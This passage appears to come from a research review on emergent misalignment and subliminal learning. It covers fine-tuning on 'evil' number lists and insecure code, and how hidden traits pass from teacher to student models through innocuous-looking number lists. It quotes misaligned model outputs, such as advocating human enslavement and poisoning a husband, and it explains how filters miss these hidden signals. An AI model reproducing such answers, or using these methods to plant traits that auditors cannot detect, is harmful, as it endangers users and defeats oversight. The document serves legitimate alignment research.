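Another possibility is that Sonnet infers what character it is supposed to play. The prompt presents the five numbers as the assistant's own earlier answers. Someone who says 14, 88 and 1488 when asked to think of a number is quite likely a neo-Nazi, and a model continuing the conversation in character might choose guests to match. If so, the numbers' connotations affect the answer only because the assistant appears to have said them.

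Harmful advice in a prompt can affect a model very differently depending on whether it is presented as examples of how the assistant answers or as documents to consult. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented the same eight pieces of dangerous advice in each form and then asked unrelated questions. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, the examples led to more misaligned answers than the documents, by 30 percentage points when the advice was about finance and 31.6 points when it was about extreme sports. With the documents, fewer than 1% of the answers were misaligned. When the researchers told the model to continue in the style of the financial documents, the rate rose from 0% to 68%.

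The effect was smaller in Grok 4.1 and absent in several other leading and open models, so capability alone doesn't make a model susceptible. Liu and colleagues didn't use numbers, but their design would work for Abram's question. A researcher could put 1488 in an invoice or a list of locker numbers and see whether the dinner guests still change. If they change only when the assistant appears to have chosen the number, the model is probably responding to its apparent role.

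### Fine-tuning on "evil" numbers

Abram's experiment followed the first demonstration of emergent misalignment, the effect that the quarantine token was meant to contain. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues, several of them at the nonprofit Truthful AI, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, the model then gave malicious answers to 20% of a selected group of questions and 5.9% of a larger group. It wrote that AI should enslave humans and suggested muffins laced with antifreeze to a user who'd had enough of her husband. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

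The flawed code alone doesn't explain the result. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 talk, Evans describes a control in which users asked for insecure code and gave a reason for wanting it. The model trained on those conversations showed practically no misalignment on the usual questions. The misalignment seems to depend on what an answer implies about the assistant. Slipping a flaw into a beginner's program suggests malice, unlike supplying one on request.

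The team then replaced the code with numbers. Each new training example was a request to continue a list of numbers, and the answers included numbers with bad associations, such as 666, 911 and 1488. When the researchers asked the resulting model how to make a quick buck, it answered, "Scam, steal, lie, cheat, manipulate."

That answer is a list, much like the training data. Evans explains that the test questions imitated the format of the training examples and required a sequence of words as the answer. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) includes the dataset of about 15,000 examples in a collection for studying emergent misalignment, and specifies that evaluators should put a list of three to eight numbers, with a request to continue it, before the test question. The result therefore doesn't show that a model trained on evil numbers becomes malicious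 in ordinary conversation.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data, and they count the evil-numbers result as an early case. Training GPT-4o on insecure code made it misaligned in general, but more so when prompts suggested a coding task, which raised the rate of misaligned answers from 20% to 65%.

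Mixing harmless data into the fine-tuning set can leave a model misaligned only on prompts related to the harmful data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when they asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. A few evil number lists in a large, mostly harmless dataset might have a similar effect, but the researchers didn't test this.

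The task probably matters too. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned models on harmful answers in three subjects and four tasks, such as giving advice and summarising. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts on the same subject. For a model trained to continue lists, the closest task would be answering a question that asks for a list.

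### Measuring the effect of the numbers

Number lists have an advantage over most other training data for studying emergent misalignment because an automatic judge is less likely to mistake carried-over training material for misalignment. Hao and Andrews point out in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (2026) that a model trained on stories may answer a serious question with a story, which the judge may mark as misaligned. A model that has learned only to write 666 has no advice about scams to carry over, so its reply about making money must draw on something it knew before the fine-tuning. In a comment on the post, Betley similarly calls the evil-numbers dataset "great" because narrow datasets are easier to work with.

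One or two striking answers still give a poor picture of what changed. Domingues and colleagues test eight kinds of behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. For each, they compare the rate $r$ before fine-tuning with the rate $r'$ afterwards, as a share of the largest increase possible:

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

If a model deceives in 50% of cases before fine-tuning and 75% afterwards, $\Delta$ is 0.5. Averaged over the 13 datasets and eight behaviours, $\Delta$ ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Models trained on insecure code gave essentially no misaligned answers to eight standard questions, yet their $\Delta$ for discrimination was 0.18. The datasets didn't include evil numbers, so a model trained on them could pass the quick-buck question and still have become more deceptive, or training on them might barely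 change an open model.

### Connotation, hidden signal or both

The meanings of 666 and 1488 are the natural explanation of the evil-numbers result, but the training data could instead, or also, carry a signal specific to the model that generated it. The researchers told a model to be evil, asked it for number sequences, and left the instruction to be evil out of the training data. That instruction probably made the model write 666 more often. It may also have changed how often the model wrote numbers like 284 or 517, in a way that reflects the model's own weights and means nothing to a reader.

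A toy calculation shows how a preference that nobody would notice could still matter. The average evidence that an outcome $o$ gives for an evil writer over an ordinary one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

$$D = \sum_o P_{\text{evil}}(o)\, \ln \frac{P_{\text{evil}}(o)}{P_{\text{ordinary}}(o)}$$

Suppose the evil writer includes 666 in 5% of its lists and the ordinary writer in 0.5%. If we consider only whether a list contains 666, $D$ is about 0.071 per list, or 7.1 for a hundred lists. Evidence of that strength multiplies the odds that the writer is evil by about 1,200.

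Suppose instead that neither writer uses 666, but the evil writer uses half of all the numbers 10% more often than the ordinary writer and the other half 10% less often. A person reading the lists would notice nothing unusual. $D$ is only 0.005 per number, but over a hundred lists of ten numbers it adds up to 5.0, which multiplies the odds by about 150.

Fine-tuning doesn't literally calculate these odds. A model could use the second kind of evidence only if it already linked the same slight preferences with evil behaviour. People don't make that link, and a model from another company probably doesn't either. A copy of the model that wrote the lists might, because the same weights produced the preferences.

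Separating the two explanations requires varying the writer and the loaded numbers independently:

| Writer of the lists | With loaded numbers | Without loaded numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A model told to be evil | Connotation and possible signal | Possible signal only |
| A random-number program | Connotation only | Neither |

The evil-numbers experiment belongs in the top left cell. Comparing its lists with lists from the same model without the evil instruction would show that the instruction matters, but not why, because removing it would change both the loaded numbers and the slight preferences.

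In *Subliminal Corruption* (2025), researchers tried to create the top right cell by taking a misaligned model's lists and removing every one that contained 666, 911, 187, 13, 420 or 69. This filter lets 14, 88 and 1488 through, so some connotations could remain. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) uses a longer filter, which also excludes 4, 18, 23, 66, 88, 101 and 404, on number lists from models told to answer only in German or to love owls. Researchers could apply the same filter to an evil model's lists, though it doesn't exclude 14. Askin and colleagues cite earlier work in which student models became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's numbers, so a hidden signal could explain at least part of the evil-numbers result.

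None of the experiments described here covers the bottom left cell, which would be the most direct test of connotation. A program could insert 666, 911 and 1488 into random lists, and insert 284, 517 and 1742 equally often into a second set of lists. If only the first set made the model misaligned, the evil associations of its numbers would be the likely cause.

Reinforcement learning also avoids an evil writer. The model trains on its own scored answers, so bad behaviour can't come from hidden patterns in a teacher's text. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for bad code or wrong advice, and it became misaligned in many of the areas tested. Researchers could test numbers the same way by rewarding a model whenever its lists contained 666 or 1488.

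### The "toxic persona" feature

Research on the internal causes of emergent misalignment has mostly used insecure code and bad advice. None of the explanations below has been tested on the evil-numbers dataset, so the claim that they apply to numbers is a prediction.

Evans argues that an aligned assistant is unlikely to write insecure code or evil numbers, but a malicious one is more likely to, so each training step can reduce the loss by making the assistant slightly more malicious. The model could limit this change to coding requests or number lists, but if every training example shows bad behaviour, nothing in the data trains it to behave well elsewhere.

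Wang and colleagues looked for this change inside GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model on insecure code and on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They then compared the model before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features trained on vectors from a middle layer.

For each feature, they measured how much its average activation on 44 test questions rose after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases. They then steered the model along each of these directions to see which ones affected its behaviour. Ten features stood out because adding them made the original GPT-4o misaligned and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

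The strongest of the ten features activated most on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. When they added it to the original GPT-4o, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 57%. The increase in its activation also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their experiments, which suggests that it could help audit models. Several of the other features related to sarcasm.

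Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many kinds of characters, including villains, from its original training text. In their account, fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the villains because they make those answers more likely, and the model then takes on the rest of their behaviour too. But the toxic persona feature alone doesn't explain all the effects of this fine-tuning. Adding it to GPT-4o led the model to recommend illegal actions in 54% of cases on a test of that behaviour, but produced no factual errors on another test, where the models trained on wrong advice gave factually wrong answers in 61 to 92% of cases.

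The feature could also respond to evil numbers. Extremists write 1488 and horror stories mention 666, so training a model to predict these numbers could strengthen some of the same characters. Researchers could test this by repeating the procedure on a model trained on number lists. They would have to use test questions in the number-list format, or they might miss the change.

Even then, a more active toxic persona feature wouldn't prove that connotations caused the misalignment, because a hidden signal could also strengthen that feature. Distinguishing the two explanations would still require the random-list experiment.

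### Why the general solution wins

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) investigates why a model trained to write insecure code often becomes broadly misaligned instead of learning only that task. Experts surveyed in advance did not predict this emergent misalignment.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues used datasets that produce a clearer effect than insecure code. The small models they trained gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent ones 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% in earlier work. A small change to the weights can be enough to produce this broad misalignment. The effect appeared even with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, which can push a layer's output along only one direction.

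Soligo and colleagues found that a narrow solution also exists, in which a model gives the harmful answers it was trained on without becoming generally misaligned. To reach it, they had to add a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions move from a reference. In simplified form:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss on the harmful examples} + \lambda D$$

A larger $\lambda$ puts more pressure on the model to keep its other behaviour unchanged. Without this penalty, training favoured the general solution, in which the model becomes generally malicious, because it was an easier way to fit the examples than learning one isolated bad habit. The general solution achieved a lower loss, was more robust when the researchers perturbed it, and had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text.

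The balance could be different for number lists, because their unusual, rigid format makes it easy for a model to tell when the new behaviour applies, which could favour a narrow solution. This would fit with the team having elicited the misalignment using questions in that format. But the answer "Scam, steal, lie, cheat, manipulate" is not a number list, so the model had learned something broader than which numbers to write. Comparing the two solutions on this dataset would show how much of the effect depends on the format.

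### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, challenge the idea that the model acquires a general evil persona. They show that vectors from the original model predict which prompts will get evil answers after fine-tuning. For each of 822 real user prompts, they took a vector from a middle layer and measured its cosine distance from the average vector for the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the models and had GPT-5.4 score how evil their answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, so prompts closer to the training prompts tended to get more evil answers. Before the harmful fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

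The −0.73 correlation somewhat overstates how well distance predicts any single answer. Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the random variation, and they report the layer with the strongest correlation. But the pattern did appear across many layers.

They then changed the format of the training data without changing what it said. For example, they turned bad medical advice into code that returned the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as advice. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. The internal changes also differed between datasets. In OLMo, the cosine similarity between the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice averaged 0.77, while the similarity between those from medical advice and insecure code averaged −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical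 advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%.

To test the persona idea more directly, Li and colleagues compared models trained on insecure code with the original models instructed to act evil. The average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.75 for the trained models and −0.08 for the instructed ones, though the instructed models varied widely, from −0.66 in OLMo to 0.69 in Gemma. They conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a complete switch to an evil character.

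A persona feature could still explain this. The toxic persona could become more active on questions that resemble the training data, which would produce the same link with distance from that data. Li and colleagues didn't measure that feature, and Wang and colleagues didn't measure distance. But the results count against the simplest version of the persona account, in which fine-tuning makes the model equally evil on every question.

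Distance also gives a simple prediction about evil numbers. Most ordinary questions should lie far from a set of number lists, while the same questions in number-list format should lie much closer and get more evil answers. The original team's tests suggest the same pattern. The distances would be easy to measure in an open model, so the prediction could be tested without relying on the comparison with code and advice.

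### Bad taste as a closer parallel

The best parallel to evil numbers may be a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences. Anders Woodruff reported in 2025 that fine-tuning on such preferences can cause emergent misalignment. A typical answer expresses "a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos". Like 666, such a preference is harmless but goes against what most people like.

Training a model on unpopular tastes has some of the same internal effects as training it on harmful advice. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B separately on unpopular tastes and bad medical advice, the resulting misalignment directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.80. So a model can become misaligned, partly along the same direction, without seeing any harmful instructions. Perhaps odd tastes make the assistant seem contrary or unpleasant, much as a fondness for 1488 makes it seem extremist.

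Fine-tuning on text that merely looks odd may not be enough to make a model misaligned. Hao and Andrews fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on ordinary conversations in which the assistant wrote only in capitals, only in lower case or without punctuation. None of these changes clearly increased misalignment compared with the unmodified conversations. They consider the test inconclusive because the original conversations already contained some badly behaved answers.

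The comparison with numbers also has limits. People state their tastes in ordinary conversation, so this dataset is close in format to the questions researchers use to test for misalignment. When Li and colleagues rewrote the tastes as code, the models became less misaligned, and the similarity with the direction from medical advice fell from 0.80 to −0.12. Number lists are at least as far from ordinary conversation as code is. If numbers work the same way as unpopular tastes, their effect should become more general when they are put into conversation, for instance by having the assistant name 1488 as its favourite number.

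## Whether particular numbers are tied to a hidden trait

The lists in the evil-numbers experiment may have carried a hidden signal as well as numbers like 666 and 1488. Their effects are hard to separate because both would push a model towards bad behaviour. To study hidden signals alone, researchers choose traits that have nothing to do with numbers, such as a fondness for owls. Alex Cloud, Owain Evans and their colleagues found that a student model can pick up this fondness from lists of numbers, and they named the effect subliminal learning.

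### The standard experiment

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with the original team's code. They start with a model such as Qwen2.5-7B and turn it into a teacher with a system prompt. The prompt says, for example, that the model loves owls, thinks about them all the time and should fill its answers with that love. They then show the teacher a few numbers and ask for up to ten more, each between 0 and 999.

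The answers look like ordinary lists of numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) gives an example from a Gemma model told to love owls. The model received 948, 434, 908, 128, 142, 275 and 130, repeated them, and added 325, 418 and 512.

The teacher generates 30,000 answers. The researchers remove any that aren't plain lists of numbers and keep 10,000 of the rest. They use LoRA to fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on these lists without the system prompt. They also train a control student on lists from the model in its ordinary state, then ask both students for their favourite animal.

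The effect can be very large, but it varies by preference and model. A Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control student. However, Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on lists from teachers that favoured those animals, and Ministral-8B acquired almost none of any teacher's preferences.

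One possible explanation is that certain numbers stand for "owl" inside the model, much as 88 stands for "Heil Hitler" among neo-Nazis. If so, an auditor could list these numbers for each model and search datasets for them. Such a list would not work if the preference is spread over many numbers or depends on where each number appears.

### Token entanglement

Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed that some numbers are tied to a hidden trait through a link they call token entanglement. Their explanation begins with the limited number of dimensions a model has for representing tokens. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) notes that a language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens with vectors of at most a few thousand numbers. A space can hold only as many mutually perpendicular vectors as it has dimensions, so some output vectors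 must overlap.

Because the score of a token $w$ is the dot product of the residual stream with its output vector $u_w$, pushing the residual stream a distance $\alpha$ along the output vector for "owl" changes the other tokens' scores too:

$$\Delta s_w = \alpha\, u_{\text{owl}} \cdot u_w$$

A token whose output vector points partly the same way as that of "owl" therefore gets a higher score as well. Two dimensions and three tokens are enough to see this. Take these output vectors, each of length one:

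$$u_{\text{owl}} = (1, 0), \qquad u_{087} = (0.8, 0.6), \qquad u_{412} = (-0.6, 0.8)$$

The dot product of "owl" with 087 is 0.8, and with 412 it is −0.6. Softmax turns the scores into these probabilities:

| Residual stream | owl | 087 | 412 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral: (0, 0) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Pushed towards "owl": (1, 0) | 49% | 41% | 10% |
| Pushed towards 087: (0.8, 0.6) | 37% | 46% | 17% |

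The middle row shows the teacher. Its system prompt makes "owl" more likely, and 087 with it, so 087 appears more often in the teacher's lists. The bottom row shows the student. Training on those lists makes 087 more likely, and the probability of "owl" rises with it from 33% to 37%, although the word never appears in the lists.

The real overlaps should be much smaller. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, and the closest of 1,000 random vectors to "owl" would reach only about 0.05. A shortage of space therefore makes some overlap unavoidable, but not a large one. The example also leaves out that the change the student learns from number lists has to carry over to a question about animals.

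### Telling a model to love 087

To find a number entangled with owls, Zur and colleagues told a model that it loved owls, asked for its favourite animal, and looked for the most probable number among the possible answers. "Owl" was the most likely answer, but 087 was also more likely than usual. They then reversed the test, telling the model that it loved the number 087 and asking for its favourite animal. The probability of "owl" rose from 1% to a level that put it among the five most likely tokens. When they told the model that it loved 23, the probability of "cat" rose from 1% to 90%.

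This worked for 12 of 18 animals, while fine-tuning on number lists had worked for seven. The two methods tended to work for the same animals. Both worked for bears, cats and penguins, and neither worked for bulls, dogs or lions.

In the original team's datasets, most animals' entangled numbers appeared more often in lists from a teacher that loved that animal than in lists from other teachers. But rare numbers can't account for the whole effect. When the teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, could write only tokens with a probability above 5%, the success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%.

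The prompting test shows that a number can affect which animal a model names as its favourite, but it doesn't show that overlapping output vectors are the reason. The sentence "You love the number 23" passes through every layer before the model answers, so the link could arise in any of them.

### Large ratios and rare animals

Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, repeated the prompting test with 56 animals on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each animal $a$ and number $n$, they divided the animal's probability after the prompt by its probability without it:

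$$\rho(a,n) = \frac{P(a \mid \text{“you love } n\text{”})}{P(a)}$$

The highest ratio for each animal among the numbers tested was above 1 for 52 of the 56 animals and above 10 for 35. It was about 500 for eagles, 1.9 for elephants and 0.1 for dogs, which means dogs became less likely.

Such ratios exaggerate the effect for animals the model rarely names. If a prompt gave every animal a probability of 1%, an animal that started at 0.01% would have a ratio of 100, and one that started at 10% would have a ratio of 0.1. Rare animals would seem highly sensitive to numbers even though the prompt made no animal more likely than another.

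In *The Owl Was Never in the Data*, an earlier account of this work, Chauhan (2025) attributed 78% of the variation in effect sizes to token frequency. That figure can't be right, because all five factors in the analysis together explained only 73%. It appears to come from a regression coefficient of −0.783, which isn't a share of variation.

The later paper handles the problem better. A token's starting probability explained 70% of the variation in the logarithm of the ratio, but only 9% of the variation in the absolute change in probability. Token frequency therefore explains much of why some ratios are so large, but it doesn't fully account for the link. Measured by absolute change, 41 of the 56 animals still became more likely. However, choosing the best number for each animal inflates that count, since some number would probably raise almost any animal's probability slightly by chance.

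The same study also gives a reason to doubt that overlap is enough. In a subset of 20 animals, the ratio was above 1 for 18 in the instruction-tuned model but for only one in the base model, even though the two models' output vectors are nearly identical (correlation 0.979). Instruction tuning may make the overlap matter, or a base model may not treat "you love" as an instruction. Chauhan and Shah suggest using a prompt that mentions the number but not love to distinguish these explanations.

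### Vector similarity in a larger model

*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) tested the overlap directly in the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The tests used 18 animals and all 1,110 strings of one to three digits, including ones with leading zeros, such as 087. Each string is a single token in these models. If overlap explains the prompting effect, numbers whose output vectors are closer to an animal's should raise that animal's probability more.

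Cosine similarity predicted the animal's score, but only slightly. The average correlation between the two was 0.188 in the smaller model and 0.108 in the larger one, so similarity explains roughly 4% and 1% of the variation in scores. The correlation was lower in the larger model for 14 of the 18 animals. The link between animals and numbers did not clearly weaken, though. Velmurugan measured this link by checking, for example, whether the numbers that a love of owls makes more likely also make owls more likely. That correlation was 0.109 in the smaller model and 0.085 in the larger, a difference small enough to be chance.

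Velmurugan then used activation patching to find out when the number starts to control the answer. The model processed two prompts with different beloved numbers. Partway through, Velmurugan copied the vector at the answer position from one run, the donor, into the other, the recipient, and let the recipient finish. A regression then estimated how far the final score $z$ of an animal, relative to the other animals, followed each prompt:

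$$z_{\text{patched}} = c + \beta\, z_{\text{donor}} + \gamma\, z_{\text{recipient}}$$

If $\beta$ is near 1 and $\gamma$ near 0, the copied vector already determines the answer. If it is the other way round, the number hasn't yet had its effect at that position. These are the values of $\beta$:

| Share of layers completed | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0.038 | 0.773 |
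| 75% | 0.592 | 0.938 |
| About 90% | 0.780 | 0.948 |
| About 97% | 0.974 | 0.984 |

High values are expected that late in a model, so the difference halfway through is more informative. By that point, the number's effect on the choice of animal is largely set in the larger model but has barely begun to form in the smaller one. The larger model has 80 layers and the smaller one has 32, but the difference remained when each had exactly eight layers left, with values of 0.948 for the larger model and 0.592 for the smaller.

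So the layers form much of the connection between the number and the animal well before the model compares the residual stream with its output vectors. The model still uses those vectors to produce every answer, so overlap could contribute at the end, but it can't be the whole explanation, especially in the larger model.

These tests concern prompts, and the link might work differently in training. Velmurugan compared the measurements from the 8B model with published results on which of 16 animal preferences students acquire. Vector similarity correlated with transfer at 0.562, but this was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The patching measure correlated at only 0.111. Transfer correlated more strongly, at 0.768, with how well a steering vector could induce the preference. That measure comes from *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank,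 Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), which attributes subliminal learning to such a vector.

### Models that split numbers

In the two Qwen3 models that Velmurugan tested, each digit is a separate token, so a number like 087 has no output vector of its own. To score it, one has to add the log probabilities of its digits, each given the ones before:

$$\log P(087) = \log P(0) + \log P(8 \mid 0) + \log P(7 \mid 08)$$

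The positive link between animals and three-digit numbers was absent with this method. The correlations were −0.050 in the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and −0.048 in the 1.7-billion-parameter one. This doesn't prove that splitting removes the link, because the Qwen models also differ from Llama in size and training data.

Correlations of 0.097 and 0.233 appeared when Velmurugan averaged the log probability over the digits instead of adding it up, and combined numbers of different lengths. They disappeared after an adjustment for length. Suppose three-digit numbers get higher average scores than single digits, and prompts that mention them also happen to raise the animal's score. The two scores will then correlate across all numbers, even if no particular three-digit number is connected to the animal.

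Zur and colleagues report their prompting results for Qwen2.5-7B, whose tokenizer also splits numbers into digits. If "23" is two tokens in that model, overlap between the output vectors of "23" and "cat" can't have raised "cat" to 90%.

### Can overlap carry a preference through training?

Overlapping output vectors can pass on a preference under some conditions. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) gave a teacher model a favourite digit and trained a student on the teacher's number lists, but excluded that digit from the student's training loss. The student still came to favour the digit, assigning it an average probability of 1.7%, about 110 times the base model's.

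Madl then removed the part of the digit's output vector that overlapped with its nearest neighbours. The preference disappeared, whereas removing a random part of the same size had no effect, so the overlap was necessary for this transfer. But 36 of the 40 nearest neighbours were numbers, so the preference had only spread from some numbers to another. Output vectors seem to lie close together mostly when their tokens are related, so the vectors for a number and "owl" are less likely to overlap strongly. Madl doesn't claim that overlap is the main way preferences pass through number lists.

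### Divergence tokens

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, tested whether students need the entangled numbers. Their students still acquired the teacher's preference without those tokens, and also when the teacher always wrote its most likely next token. The second result rules out the explanation that the preference is passed on only through random sampling, where a slightly raised probability for a rare number such as 087 would show up over many draws.

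Next they shuffled the numbers across a teacher's lists. Shuffling keeps every 087 in the dataset but separates it from the numbers and the request that preceded it. If 087 itself stood for owls, the student should still learn the preference, but transfer fell sharply in both Qwen and Gemma. Cloud and colleagues had found the same drop in GPT-4.1 nano. Slight changes to the wording of the prompts also usually suppressed transfer, which would be unexpected if the numbers themselves carried the preference.

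What mattered were tokens at which teachers with different preferences would make different choices, which Schrodi and colleagues call divergence tokens. To find them, the researchers take a list by the owl teacher and check, at each position, what teachers that love other animals would have written next. Let $x_{<t}$ be the text before position $t$. The token there is a divergence token if, for at least one other teacher,

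$$\arg\max_w P_{\text{owl}}(w \mid x_{<t}) \neq \arg\max_w P_{\text{other}}(w \mid x_{<t})$$

For example, after "284, 517," the owl teacher and the cat teacher might both continue with 6, so you can't tell from that 6 which of them wrote the list. A few tokens later, the owl teacher might write 4 where the cat teacher would have written 9. That 4 is a divergence token, though another 4 in the same list might not be. Only about 5 to 18% of tokens are divergence tokens.

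The researchers then trained students on complete lists but computed the loss on only some of the tokens:

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The student still acquired the preference when $m_t$ was 1 for divergence tokens and 0 for all others, but it acquired little or none of it when these values were reversed.

This result is less surprising than it sounds, because a token that every teacher would have written carries little information about which animal the student's teacher preferred. Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but they don't explain how a 4 in the right place increases a model's preference for owls.

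Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, 2026) confirmed the finding in three other models, with three animals each. Of the methods they compared for identifying the responsible tokens, selecting divergence tokens worked best overall. Counting each list's divergence tokens was much less useful for choosing which whole lists to remove, perhaps because the important tokens are scattered over many lists.

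A student doesn't need most of the divergence tokens to acquire a trait. Working with Qwen2.5-3B, Weckbecker and colleagues used a different method to rank tokens by their estimated influence on a preference for dogs. The top 10% produced the same effect as the full dataset but included only a fifth of the divergence tokens.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) gives a reason why so few tokens are enough. For 7,288 lists by an owl-loving Qwen model, the researchers measured how much more or less likely each token was under an owl prompt than under neutral prompts. On average, the five tokens with the largest differences made up about 67% of the total difference in a list. Most of the other tokens were about equally likely under both kinds of prompt.

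### When number frequencies are enough

If order matters as much as the shuffling tests suggest, lists of independent random numbers should transmit nothing. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this with small base models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They fine-tuned a teacher to prefer an animal, collected the first number from each of 10,000 of its lists, and counted how often each number appeared. They then took lists from the original model and replaced every number with a random draw from those frequencies, so that no number depended on the prompt or on the numbers before it.

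In three versions of Pythia-160M, students trained on these lists still acquired 40 to 92% of the preference that the teacher's real lists produced. In four OLMo models with about a billion parameters, they acquired only 5 to 36%. Number frequencies can therefore account for most of the transferred preference in one model and little of it in another. The earlier shuffling tests used larger, instruction-tuned models, which may explain the different results, but no experiment has varied size and instruction tuning separately.

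Even in Pythia, this doesn't show that each animal is tied to one number. The random lists reproduce the frequencies of all the numbers, so the signal could consist of tiny shifts in hundreds of them. In a reproduction with Qwen2.5-7B, van der Weijden and colleagues found no single number that identified a panda-loving teacher. They trained a simple classifier to tell that teacher's lists from ordinary ones. Given one list of each kind, it would rank the panda list higher 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Both kinds of list favoured numbers with consecutive digits, such as 123 and 678.

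They also tried lists of single digits, and transfer became consistently stronger for every animal except pandas. They had expected it to weaken, since a teacher choosing among ten numbers has less room to encode a preference than one choosing among a thousand. The same ten digits carry preferences for eagles, wolves and phoenixes, so the digits can't each be reserved for one animal. The signal must lie in their proportions, their order or both.

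### An accidental link

The changes in a teacher's lists could come from connotations or from chance features of its weights. Hadley and Gultepe call the first kind of change semantic and the second non-semantic. A teacher that loves cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. But the number that made Qwen favour cats was 23, which has no obvious connection with them.

The numbers that Zur and colleagues linked with eagles include 747, which is also an aircraft, so ordinary text about flight could have connected the two. The arrangement of output vectors is also not entirely accidental. Madl listed a token's 40 nearest neighbours in each of two Pythia models trained separately on similar text. On average, 66% of the neighbours listed for at least one model were listed for both. Models trained on similar text may therefore share some odd links between numbers and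 animals, but that remains untested.

For most numbers, chance is still the better explanation for a link to a hidden trait. Hadley and Gultepe found that adding random noise to the weights shared by teacher and student made transfer stronger, which is hard to explain if transfer depends on learned associations. The link between 666 and evil, by contrast, comes from human writing, so it should also hold in other models wherever 666 appears in a list.

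Researchers could use this difference to test the evil-numbers dataset by shuffling its numbers among the lists before training. Every 666 and 1488 would remain in the data, so any effect of their connotations should largely survive. A hidden signal that depends on the preceding numbers should mostly disappear, as it did in GPT-4.1 nano. A signal in the frequencies of ordinary numbers, like the one in Pythia, would also survive, so researchers would still need lists from a random-number program to rule it out.

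## How a student model learns a trait from meaningless numbers

A teacher model's preference for cats could change its number lists through connotations, such as a cat's nine lives, or through accidental connections between animals and numbers in the model's weights. Hadley and Gultepe tried to tell these explanations apart by adding random noise to a model's weights before running the usual number-list experiment. The noise should obscure some learned associations, weakening the transfer if it depends on them. It should also create more accidental connections, so the transfer should get stronger if those are the cause.

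### Adding noise to the weights

Hadley and Gultepe changed each weight matrix $W$ like this:

$$W \leftarrow W + \sigma\,\text{std}(W)\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a matrix of independent random numbers with a standard deviation of one. They set $\sigma$ to 0.10 for Gemma-2B and 0.15 for Llama-3.1-8B, the highest values at which the models could still follow instructions. In Llama, they had to leave the attention weights unchanged. The same noisy copy served as both teacher and student, so both had the same noise in their weights.

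With noise, the shift towards the teacher's animal was 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama, averaged over ten random seeds. The noise alone barely changed the models' preferences.

So a preference can probably pass through connections that have no meaning. The test doesn't show how much of the transfer in an ordinary model works this way. The noise was so small that the new weights still correlate with the old ones at about 0.99, so most learned associations probably survived. The noise may have added accidental connections without removing meaningful ones.

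Noise could also make a student easier to change. Giving the teacher and student different noise would help rule this out, because the extra transfer should then disappear if it depends on shared accidents. Hadley and Gultepe suggest this variant but didn't run it. They also tested only two models and, in most set-ups, eight animals.

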